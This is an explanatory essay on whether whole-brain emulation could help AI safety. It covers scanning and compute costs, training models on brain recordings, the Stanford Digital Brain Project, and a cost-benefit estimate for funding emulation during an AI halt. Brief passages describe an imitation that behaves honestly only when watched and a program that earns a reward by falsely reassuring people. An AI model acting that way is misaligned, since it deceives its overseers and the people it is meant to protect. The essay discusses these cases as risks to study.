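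The mouse comes next because scanning destroys the brain. If technicians scanned a person and then found they had missed an important molecule, they could not scan that brain again. Emulating a complete mouse would show whether the scan had captured enough and whether the rules worked outside a dish. The memo's author thinks a careful project might also try monkeys.

He estimates that the whole process would take roughly six months if nearly everything succeeds the first time, slightly less than the sum of his shortest estimates for the individual steps, and says it could easily take more than twelve. Checking behavior over long periods is especially hard. Even if an emulation ran at five times human speed, investigators would need about ten weeks to see whether its character stayed stable over a year of its experience.

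The last step also requires an enormous number of microscopes. The best current pipeline for swollen tissue can image about 1.3 cubic millimeters a year per microscope, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters. Faster optics, which engineers have built but not yet combined with this method at the necessary sharpness, would cut the job from about 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000. To finish the imaging in three months, a project would need

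16,000 × 4 = 64,000 microscopes.

The world makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The memo's author considers the microscopes simple enough to mass-produce, and he allows about $10 billion for equipment. His two-to-four-month scan is possible only if factories start making them well before the mouse results are in, which means committing billions of dollars to a design that those results might show to be wrong.

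All this assumes that technicians slice and photograph a dead brain. The nanotechnology proposal assumes that they don't, so the memo's floor doesn't strictly apply to it. The author doubts that even a superintelligence would find a fundamentally better method, though he admits that he did not look into it very hard. One of his reasons is that getting petabytes of data out of a living brain would require an extraordinary rate of transmission. By his own estimate, however, the wiring amounts to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, and reading that out over a month takes

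1.7 × 10¹⁶ / 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6.5 billion bits a second,

which a single optical fiber can carry. His stronger reason is about access. Some sensor has to get within reach of 170 trillion synapses without harming them, and existing methods are either far too coarse or can see only about a millimeter deep. His estimate is therefore best read as a minimum for methods that people already understand.

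Even that minimum is a problem for the 2022 proposal. One participant in the thread expected that, once some group knew how to build AGI, an AGI system would destroy the world within a few years unless someone intervened. Taking seven to twenty months before the first emulation could start work would use up much of that time.

### What an emulation would cost to run

The memo measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI. It starts from the more detailed of two brain models in Zanichelli and colleagues' assessment, which updates every synapse 10,000 times a second with about eight operations each time:

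1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind per second, so running the model at normal speed would take about 200,000 chips. In practice it would take more, because the chips would spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nearly all of those updates change nothing. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which in theory cuts the arithmetic for synapses several hundredfold. The memo estimates a smaller saving of 10 to 50 times for the whole simulation, because neurons still need constant updating and chips handle scattered data badly. Less precise arithmetic would double the speed again. About 5,000 chips would then be enough for the calculations.

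But the computer also has to hold every synapse's current state in memory, including the traces of recent activity that allow it to learn. That takes about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes:

3.5 × 10¹⁵ / (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 44,000 chips.

The memo rounds this to 40,000 chips for its pessimistic case, which would cost $80,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. The central estimate is 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour, and the optimistic one is half that. Both lower estimates assume that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves, which no one has shown in a simulation of this type. Without this saving, the memo's own reasoning supports the pessimistic case.

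On the central estimate, an hour of an emulated person's thinking would cost $8,000 even if the emulation ran at five times normal speed, while an hour of a senior professional's time costs about $200. Nobody would hire emulated workers at that price, so Hanson's economy of copied workers could not begin. The same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a large language model at once.

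### The four-year lead again

If emulations can run at no more than about five times human speed, as the memo estimates, the four-year lead in Salamon's example becomes 20 years of research instead of 4,000. Speed is limited because the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and every chip has to finish its calculations and exchange results before the next step can begin. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, less than the calculation alone takes.

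A richer leader could divide the brain among more chips and go somewhat faster. With 200,000 chips, the calculation for each step would take about one microsecond, which at a 25-fold speed would leave about three microseconds for communication. If that were enough, the four years would become a century, at $400,000 an hour for each emulation. But this kind of hardware could not reach a thousandfold speed at any price, because even at a hundredfold speed a step lasts only one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

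Getting AGI before emulation reduces the gain further. If the leader needs a year after AGI to produce an emulation, only three years of its lead remain, which the emulated researchers would experience as 15. Computers would also seem only five times slower to them, so they would have little more reason than biological researchers to work out a theory before experimenting.

There would also be few of them. The memo uses the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, which implies that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of these could run 20 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do as much thinking as about 100 people, and they would cost about $28 billion over four years. The 2022 proposal called for thousands of copies, but at 20,000 chips each, 2,000 copies would use every AI chip in the world.

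### Where these estimates are weak

The running cost could fall sharply if developers can train a smaller neural network to reproduce what an emulation does, a technique called distillation. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations per second were probably enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That is several hundred times less than the memo's central estimate. About 15 H100s could supply that much computing power for $30 an hour, less than a professional's time costs.

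According to the memo, distillation could probably reproduce a few seconds of a person's behavior fairly cheaply. Whether it could reproduce how someone's memories and beliefs change over months is much less certain, because the training data might have to include months or years of the emulation's life. By the memo's figures, money would not be a serious obstacle, since a year of experience at five times human speed takes about 1,750 hours and costs $70 million, compared with billions for the scan. But nobody knows how many such years the training would need, or whether the small network would continue to develop as the person would have. Producing the data might also wrong the emulated person, who would have to live through it.

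Even a successful distillation may not make emulations competitive. The author argues that the brain evolved under limits that computers don't have, and that much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. An AI designed for a task can leave that activity out, but a faithful copy of a person has to keep some of it. This is a good argument about ordinary work, but it doesn't apply where someone needs a particular person's judgment.

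The learning rules are a larger uncertainty. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds, but how synapses change over hours and days depends on chemistry that today's models leave out. To learn these rules, researchers would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it, wait, then preserve it and examine its molecules. Preserving a neuron kills it, so each one would yield a single measurement. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, but a million might cost about $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

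Researchers could instead simulate the chemistry. This currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, and a recent simulation of ten seconds in a single dendritic spine used about 2,400 hours of processor time. AI can't make cells mature sooner, but it could make the simulations more efficient. If it improved them enough, researchers might need only one batch of real neurons to check the results, and the first step could take closer to three months than twelve. Most of this work would go into the first emulation, because people probably differ much more in their wiring than in the rules by which their synapses change.

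The same ignorance means emulations could cost far more to run. The estimate of 40,000 chips is based on about 20 bytes of memory per synapse. If learning depends on the concentrations of a hundred chemicals at each synapse, as level six of the 2008 roadmap supposes, storing them would take about 34 petabytes, even at two bytes per chemical. That would require more than 400,000 chips and cost about $850,000 an hour.

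Better hardware would help, especially chips with more memory. With four times the memory per chip, the central estimate falls from 20,000 chips to 5,000, but calculation speed then becomes a limit too. Each chip would have four times as many neurons to update, so unless it also calculated faster, the emulation could run at only about twice human speed. Cheaper chips could bring the price of an emulation below a human wage, but they would also make AI cheaper, so they might not do much to close the price gap with AI systems that run on the same machines.

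### Emulation without a deadline

Most of these objections concern the first months or years after AGI, so they matter much less to someone who wants emulation as a way to survive death. If technicians can preserve a brain well enough, it can wait until scanning is cheap and the learning rules are known. Running one person at normal speed would cost about $350 million a year at the memo's central figure. The 2008 roadmap used a trend in which ordinary computing gets ten times cheaper every 6.4 years. If that continued, the cost would fall to about $35,000 a year in roughly 26 years. The trend may not last that long, but the plan could still succeed if the drop took 50 years.

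Emulations might also help settle what advanced AI should aim for. In the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one contributor defends a plan in which uploaded people would work out their own values. Some might be unable to, but those who succeeded could prosper. An emulation is valuable under such a plan because it can continue a particular person's thinking.

The memo also describes a less ambitious version, in which researchers study an emulation as a working example of human values, but argues that they probably wouldn't need one. Language models already contain a detailed picture of human values and moral reasoning, and researchers can interview, survey and experiment on living people without killing them. Neuroscience would probably reveal how the brain's reward system shapes values long before anyone completed an emulation. Long reflection is also the hardest part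 of human thinking to emulate accurately, because errors in the learning rules have the most time to build up.

His reply is convincing about what people value now, but weaker about what a person would come to value after much longer thought, because a model trained on human writing may predict that badly and a survey can't measure it. Emulations also allow experiments that can't be done on living people. Schons thinks their unique advantage is that researchers can manipulate them like any computer model while keeping the realism of an actual nervous system. The author grants that emulations may be desirable in the long run as better carriers of human values, and he limits his skepticism to the early part of the transition.

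Any plan that gives emulations time to reflect also has to keep them from falling behind. In *A world of competing human emulations*, one contributor imagines that uploading works perfectly and that the worst candidates are banned from it. Even then, if one company or government uses only uploaded humans and a rival is willing to go further, the contributor expects competition to force a leap to a superintelligence with essentially alien goals. The problem is worse at the memo's prices, because the rival could run more than a thousand AI systems on the chips that one uploaded person needs.

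## Who still backs emulation for the sake of AI safety

Few people now propose racing to copy a human brain before advanced AI arrives. Most people who still connect emulation with AI safety support cheaper or more conditional plans. Some want to train AI on recordings of human brains, which might produce a humanlike system without a complete scan. Others want maps of the brain's wiring, either to learn where human motives come from or as a fallback in case AI progress stalls. Some who favor a worldwide halt to advanced AI hope that emulation could catch up during the halt.

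### Training networks on brain recordings

A low-fidelity emulation is a model trained on recordings of a person's brain activity and behavior until it responds much as that person would. Its developers feed a neural network what the person saw and heard, compare its output with the recordings, adjust its connections to reduce the difference, and repeat. They don't have to slice a brain or work out how synapses change.

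The essayist Gwern Branwen described a related method in 2018 in *WBE and DRL*, crediting the idea to a Reddit user called starspawn0. Developers can use data from brains to guide ordinary deep learning. Branwen thought people overlooked this option because they assumed developers must either train a mind from scratch or copy somebody's brain neuron by neuron. For example, an eye tracker can record where drivers look, and a network trained to predict their gaze no longer has to learn unaided which parts of the road matter.

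In his more ambitious version, many people look at the same images while researchers record their brains. The developer trains a copy of a starting network to match one person's recordings, then adjusts the starting network so that later copies will fit better. After many rounds with different people, the starting network should contain what their brains have in common and need little data to match someone new. This network is neuromorphic AI because it doesn't copy any particular person. Further training on one person's recordings would turn it into a low-fidelity emulation of that person.

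Branwen also suggested using brain activity as a reward. People find it hard to label moral judgments or feelings of safety and fairness, but their brains respond to them, and a program could learn to act in ways that produce the right response.

He did not present any of this as a way to make AI safe. His one remark about AI risk was that a network that imitates brains could plausibly reach AGI long before emulation, because it needs neither a full scan nor the computing power to simulate every neuron. That should worry anyone who accepts the spill-over argument. He also admitted that the methods were not necessarily the best at any task, and suspected that training on more ordinary data would usually work better.

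The 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* did apply the idea to safety. It starts from people's ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world without doing much damage, and cooperate. If those abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, an AI system might acquire some of them by training on brain data. The roadmap treats this as separate from building detailed biological models of the brain. Its goal is also more modest than that of Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, whose organizers hoped for software with human values from the start.

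### Whether values come with the imitation

A man who hands back extra change to a cashier may be honest, or he may have noticed the camera above the till. Both kinds of man behave the same way in a laboratory, where they know that researchers are watching. A network trained on those sessions can match the man's choices perfectly without learning which kind he is. The difference would appear only when the copy believed that nobody was watching, which is when its owners most need to trust it.

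Supporters of low-fidelity emulation reasonably answer that brain recordings contain information that behavior does not. Guilt and fear of getting caught presumably look different in the brain, so a model that has to match both a person's choices and their brain activity has fewer ways to be wrong. This extra information is the best reason to record brains, since language models already learn from an enormous amount of human behavior through writing.

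How much it helps depends on how much the recordings reveal. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes a study that built a simulation for each of 6,986 people from resting brain scans. Each simulation has 90 connected regions, and the researchers adjusted it until its signals resembled that person's scan. Among 2,018 of the participants, personal models matched the recorded activity 12% better on average than group models, and only 19 people showed no improvement. So even coarse scans pick up real differences between individuals.

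But a model with 90 regions does not contain anyone's memories or opinions, and the study did not claim that it did. Its scans measure neural activity only indirectly, and different mechanisms can produce the same signal. The man with the change presents the same problem at the level of the brain.

Rewarding a program for producing a particular brain response creates another difficulty. A program rewarded whenever people's brain activity shows that they feel safe can earn the reward by protecting them or by falsely reassuring them. Developers would have to measure whether people were actually safe, which they can't do from brain signals.

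### Stanford's digital brain

The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced by the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute on 2 November 2026, will show how far training on human brain recordings can go. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the scientists plan to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. The donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford did not disclose how much they gave.

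The sponsors of the Stanford Digital Brain Project don't present it as AI safety work. Its stated goals are to understand the brain and guide treatment for brain disorders (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Stanford Digital Brain Project*, 2026), and to speed up the detection and treatment of those disorders (Chan, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, 2026). The project matters here because low-fidelity emulation would work only if the same technique does.

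The researchers plan ten rounds of experiments. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner measures blood flow and oxygen throughout the brain at a scale of about a millimeter. A second machine measures the brain's magnetic fields thousandths of a second apart but locates their source less precisely. The machines record one after the other, so the model has to learn to combine their data.

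The project's central hypothesis is that a model required to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behavior, will describe brain activity in finer detail than either machine can. The researchers suggest the model might rival measurements from inside the skull.

Some arithmetic shows how much the model would have to fill in. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons in 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so a cubic millimeter holds about 70,000 of them on average. The plan allows about 140 hours per person. If a scanner measured every cubic millimeter once a second for all of that time (an assumption made here for simplicity), it would collect

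1.2 million × 140 × 3,600 ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ measurements.

The brain has about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so there would be one measurement for every 280 synapses. The measurements contain much less useful information than their number suggests, because neighboring points and successive seconds resemble each other. Recordings like these can't determine a particular person's wiring. The model would have to rely on what all brains share, but a developer who wants a copy of someone trustworthy cares about what is particular to that person's brain.

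The method works better when researchers can record individual cells. Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (2025) describes a model of the part of the mouse brain that processes vision. Researchers trained it on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching movie clips, after which it could predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to images. Vision is also a favorable case, because experimenters control what the animal sees and the neurons respond almost at once, whereas a person's loyalty to a friend may not show for years.

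Stanford's researchers will test their model on conditions they left out of its training, on other laboratories' data, and against simpler models. They will also measure how its accuracy improves as they add data. Low-fidelity emulation will look more feasible if accuracy keeps rising with more hours of recording, but if it levels off early, another 14,000 hours of the same kind would not help much. Settling the question about values would still require testing how a model chooses in situations unlike any it trained on.

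The Transmitter says questions remain about whether the project is useful or feasible. It calls the model a "digital twin", a term some researchers define more strictly. In a recent review, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that a digital twin must represent one living person and keep changing as new measurements of that person arrive. By that standard, a single model trained on 100 people is not a twin of any of them. Zhang and colleagues would also judge a brain model by how much biological data constrains it rather than by its number of neurons.

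The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises to make the project's data and models freely available to researchers worldwide. This is good scientific practice, but it would also let AI developers use whatever the project discovers about how brains process information.

### Byrnes on wiring maps

Steven Byrnes wants researchers to map brains even if nobody ever emulates one. He thinks the cortex, striatum and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, which acquire their content from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn circuits that, among other jobs, help determine what a person finds rewarding, and he thinks human social instincts come from these circuits. Someone who understood only the learning algorithms could build a capable AI but would not know how to make it care about anyone. Byrnes therefore hopes neuroscientists will decode the inborn circuits first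 and the learning algorithms much later.

He thinks the field is doing the reverse. Researchers who are good at algorithms mostly study the cortex and ask how reward signals change what the brain has learned. Few ask how the brain calculates those signals. The cortex is also easier to understand because its structure is fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus has hundreds of small circuits that each work in their own way. Scientists have studied the circuits that matter for well-known diseases, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity, and neglected most of the others.

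Wiring maps could help correct the order. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal happened to learn. It resembles a list of the connection strengths in a trained neural network, which reveals little about how the network was trained. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the wiring is much of what Byrnes wants to understand. He wrote that he would happily trade 20 papers based on functional MRI, the scanning method Stanford will use, for one that traced connections between neurons. He would prefer maps of human brains, because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. The maps would still need a lot of interpretation and further experiments.

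The main weakness of his case is that it assumes AGI will be built on the brain's principles. If AGI comes from today's methods instead, its motives will come from human writing and its developers' feedback, and a diagram of the hypothalamus may have no obvious use. Timing is also a problem. In 2023 he hoped for complete maps of primate brains in the 2020s, but as of 2026 nobody has finished mapping even a mouse brain.

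His argument also supports a much smaller project than mapping whole human brains. The human hypothalamus takes up about 4 of the brain's 1,200 cubic centimeters. The 2026 memo puts the current cost of scanning a whole human brain with electron microscopes at roughly $100 billion, and a proportional share of that is

$100 billion × 4 / 1,200 ≈ $330 million.

A map of the hypothalamus alone would lose track of fibers that come from other regions, so researchers might not know what some of its circuits were responding to. But it could be ready years before a map of the whole brain and, as Byrnes wants, it would reveal almost nothing about the cortex.

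### Koene's hedge against a slowdown

Randal Koene has a different reason to start now. He wrote *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene 2024) in June 2024 in response to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted very rapid AI progress. Aschenbrenner measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and estimated that it would grow more than ten-billionfold over the decade. Better chips had previously brought growth of 10 to 30 times per decade.

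Much of that growth can happen only once. Developers can move from general-purpose chips to specialized ones, and they can raise spending on a computing cluster from a few million dollars to $100 billion or perhaps $1 trillion. After that, Aschenbrenner expected spending to grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year, so another tenfold increase would take 116 years. He thought AGI might be a long way off if it had not arrived by the early 2030s.

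Koene considered the possibility that scaling fails, which the essay had mostly left aside. In that case, he argued, AI developers will need new ideas, which may have to come from the brain. The world will know within a few years whether scaling has worked, so anyone who wants to hedge should support emulation now. He recommended emulation over neuroscience in general because the brain's regions use different methods that work together, and a study of one region would miss this. He also wanted models of actual circuits from a particular brain, so that researchers could follow a single thought from start to finish and test what causes it.

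This is a hedge against failing to build AGI, and Koene doesn't argue that the result would be safe. People worried about AI risk have a reason to reject it, because it makes spill-over the purpose of the research. If AI progress stalls, they gain time to work on safety, and searching the brain for the missing idea would take that time away.

A safety version of the hedge would use the stall to finish a human emulation before anyone builds AGI. Even on Schons's optimistic estimate, a generic human emulation would not arrive until the late 2040s, so a stall that began in the early 2030s would have to last about 15 years. The plan would also require that nobody use the project's findings to build brain-like AI during that time. Byrnes thinks researchers will understand the brain before they can copy it, which implies that somebody probably would use them.

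Both versions would need more than additional wiring maps. Carboncopies, the foundation that published Koene's essay, said in December 2025 that structural data had improved so much that the main difficulty was now building working models from the data and checking them. Its largest research project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, therefore concentrates on models. The foundation added that recording activity in living brains remained hard.

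### Emulation during a halt

MIRI now calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky has suggested using the time to make some people much more intelligent, so they might work out how to build AI safely. Uploading is one possible way to do this, and some supporters of a halt hope it will be developed during one. But a supporter can prefer biological enhancement, or think a halt worthwhile even if neither is developed.

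A halt to AGI development would remove one of the main objections to emulation and weaken another. Nobody would need to finish an emulation before AGI arrived. It would also matter less that running one costs many times a professional's wage, because no more capable AI would be available to do the work instead. The 2026 memo, which is skeptical of nearly every other use of emulation, describes this as the most favorable case for it.

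The plan then depends on when the halt begins. If governments stop AI development before AGI, human researchers will have to do the neuroscience, which may take several decades. The halt has to last that long while computers get cheaper and cheating gets easier. If governments act after AGI exists and let it do the research, the first emulation might take a year or so. But they would then be letting AGI study human brains after halting AI development because they feared such systems.

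Enforcement would be awkward in either case. The memo's central estimate is that an emulation needs about 20,000 AI chips, and inspectors enforcing a halt would be looking for concentrations of that hardware. Governments would have to exempt the emulation project and then make sure that nobody used its chips, or its discoveries about learning, to build brain-like AI. Bradley and Saad's imagined company, OpenMind, begins its work during such a pause, but the pause would not make its ethical difficulties any less serious.

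Supporters can reply that a halt to AI development needs a way to end. Governments may be more willing to maintain one for 20 years if they expect it to produce trusted people who can then develop AI safely. This argument is plausible, but it applies equally to biological enhancement, which doesn't need large computers.

### What $100 million would buy

The 2026 memo tries to put a value on funding emulation for use during a halt. It estimates how much sooner the money would produce an emulation, how likely that speedup is to matter, and how likely the world is to be in a position to benefit.

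He assumed that AGI arrives and does most of the research, so that money spent beforehand saves only a little time afterwards:

| AGI arrives in | Field's total spending before then | Share added by $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
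| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

He took 0.3 months, or about nine days, as the typical saving. That saving matters only if the halt would collapse in the nine days between the emulation's arrival with the money and its arrival without it.

Let h be the chance per month that the halt collapses, T the number of months needed to build an emulation with the extra money, and Δ the number of months saved. The chance that the halt survives to month T is e^(−hT). The chance that it then collapses within the next Δ months is about hΔ, when that is small. The chance that the money makes the difference is therefore about

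V = hΔ·e^(−hT).

To find the value of h that makes V largest, set its derivative to zero:

Δ·e^(−hT)·(1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T.

Substituting this back gives the maximum, V = Δ/(eT). With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, it is

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

The money is most useful when the halt is expected to last about as long as it takes to build an emulation. Even then, the money has less than a 1 in 100 chance of making a difference.

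Since nobody can count on a halt of exactly the right length, the author used 0.3%. The formula gives that value for a halt expected to last about three and a half months or about seven years, and a higher value for anything in between. It gives 0.6% for an expected three years, so his figure is somewhat pessimistic for halts of moderate length. It gives 0.12% for an expected 20 years.

He then guessed that there is a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would provide safety that nobody could get more cheaply. He put the chance that world politics would allow a halt, if so, at another 10%. If both hold and emulations arrive in time, he assumed that they cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The result is

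0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. In other words, $100 million would lower the chance of catastrophe by about three in a million.

Smaller grants do better in his estimate because he expected the first dollars to save the most time. He estimated that $10 million would save 0.15 months, which works out to 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, and that $1 billion would save half a month, or 0.05 basis points per billion. He thought the smaller grant might be worth making but the larger one clearly was not.

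The two 10% guesses have no data behind them, and the result changes in proportion to each. For a $100 million grant, with everything else as in the memo:

| Chance that emulations are useful | Chance of a halt, if they are | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.5 |

If both guesses are 30%, the result is nine times the memo's, and above the 1.5 that its author thought might justify a $10 million grant. It falls to a tenth of the memo's if both are 3%, and neither view is unreasonable. The guesses are also connected to the chance of collapse, because a world that cooperates well enough to agree on a halt would probably make it last longer. If the chance of a halt rose from 10% to 30% but its expected length rose to 20 years, V would fall from 0.3% to 0.12%, and the result would be only slightly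 higher than before.

People who favor emulation have several replies, one of which is to dispute the nine-day estimate. The author assumed that finding the rules by which synapses change is the step that delays everything else, and that little of this work can be done before AGI. If an early program found most of those rules and saved three months, the result would be ten times higher. He considered such a program the most valuable thing to fund in advance, but also the least likely to succeed.

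They can also point out that the calculation covers only a halt that begins after AGI, while most people who call for one want it to begin earlier. Suppose an emulation would take 20 years of ordinary research and the money saved one year of that. In the most favorable case, the chance of making a difference would be

12 / (2.718 × 240) ≈ 1.8%,

twice the memo's maximum. The saved year is an invented figure, but it isn't absurd for a field that spends only tens of millions of dollars a year. This reply requires a halt that is expected to last about 20 years, which is much harder to believe in than one that lasts 12 months.

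Other supporters want the research for different reasons. Schons values emulations mainly as tools for science and medicine, and Byrnes expects wiring maps to help with AI safety whether or not they lead to an emulation. The memo leaves out these benefits and any long-term use of emulations after superintelligence arrives.

He also left out some downsides, including the possibility that emulations would be dangerous or that developers would mistreat them. He calculated the effect on AI progress separately. By his estimates, spending $100 million would make an emulation arrive nine days sooner after AGI, but would also make AGI arrive about one day sooner.
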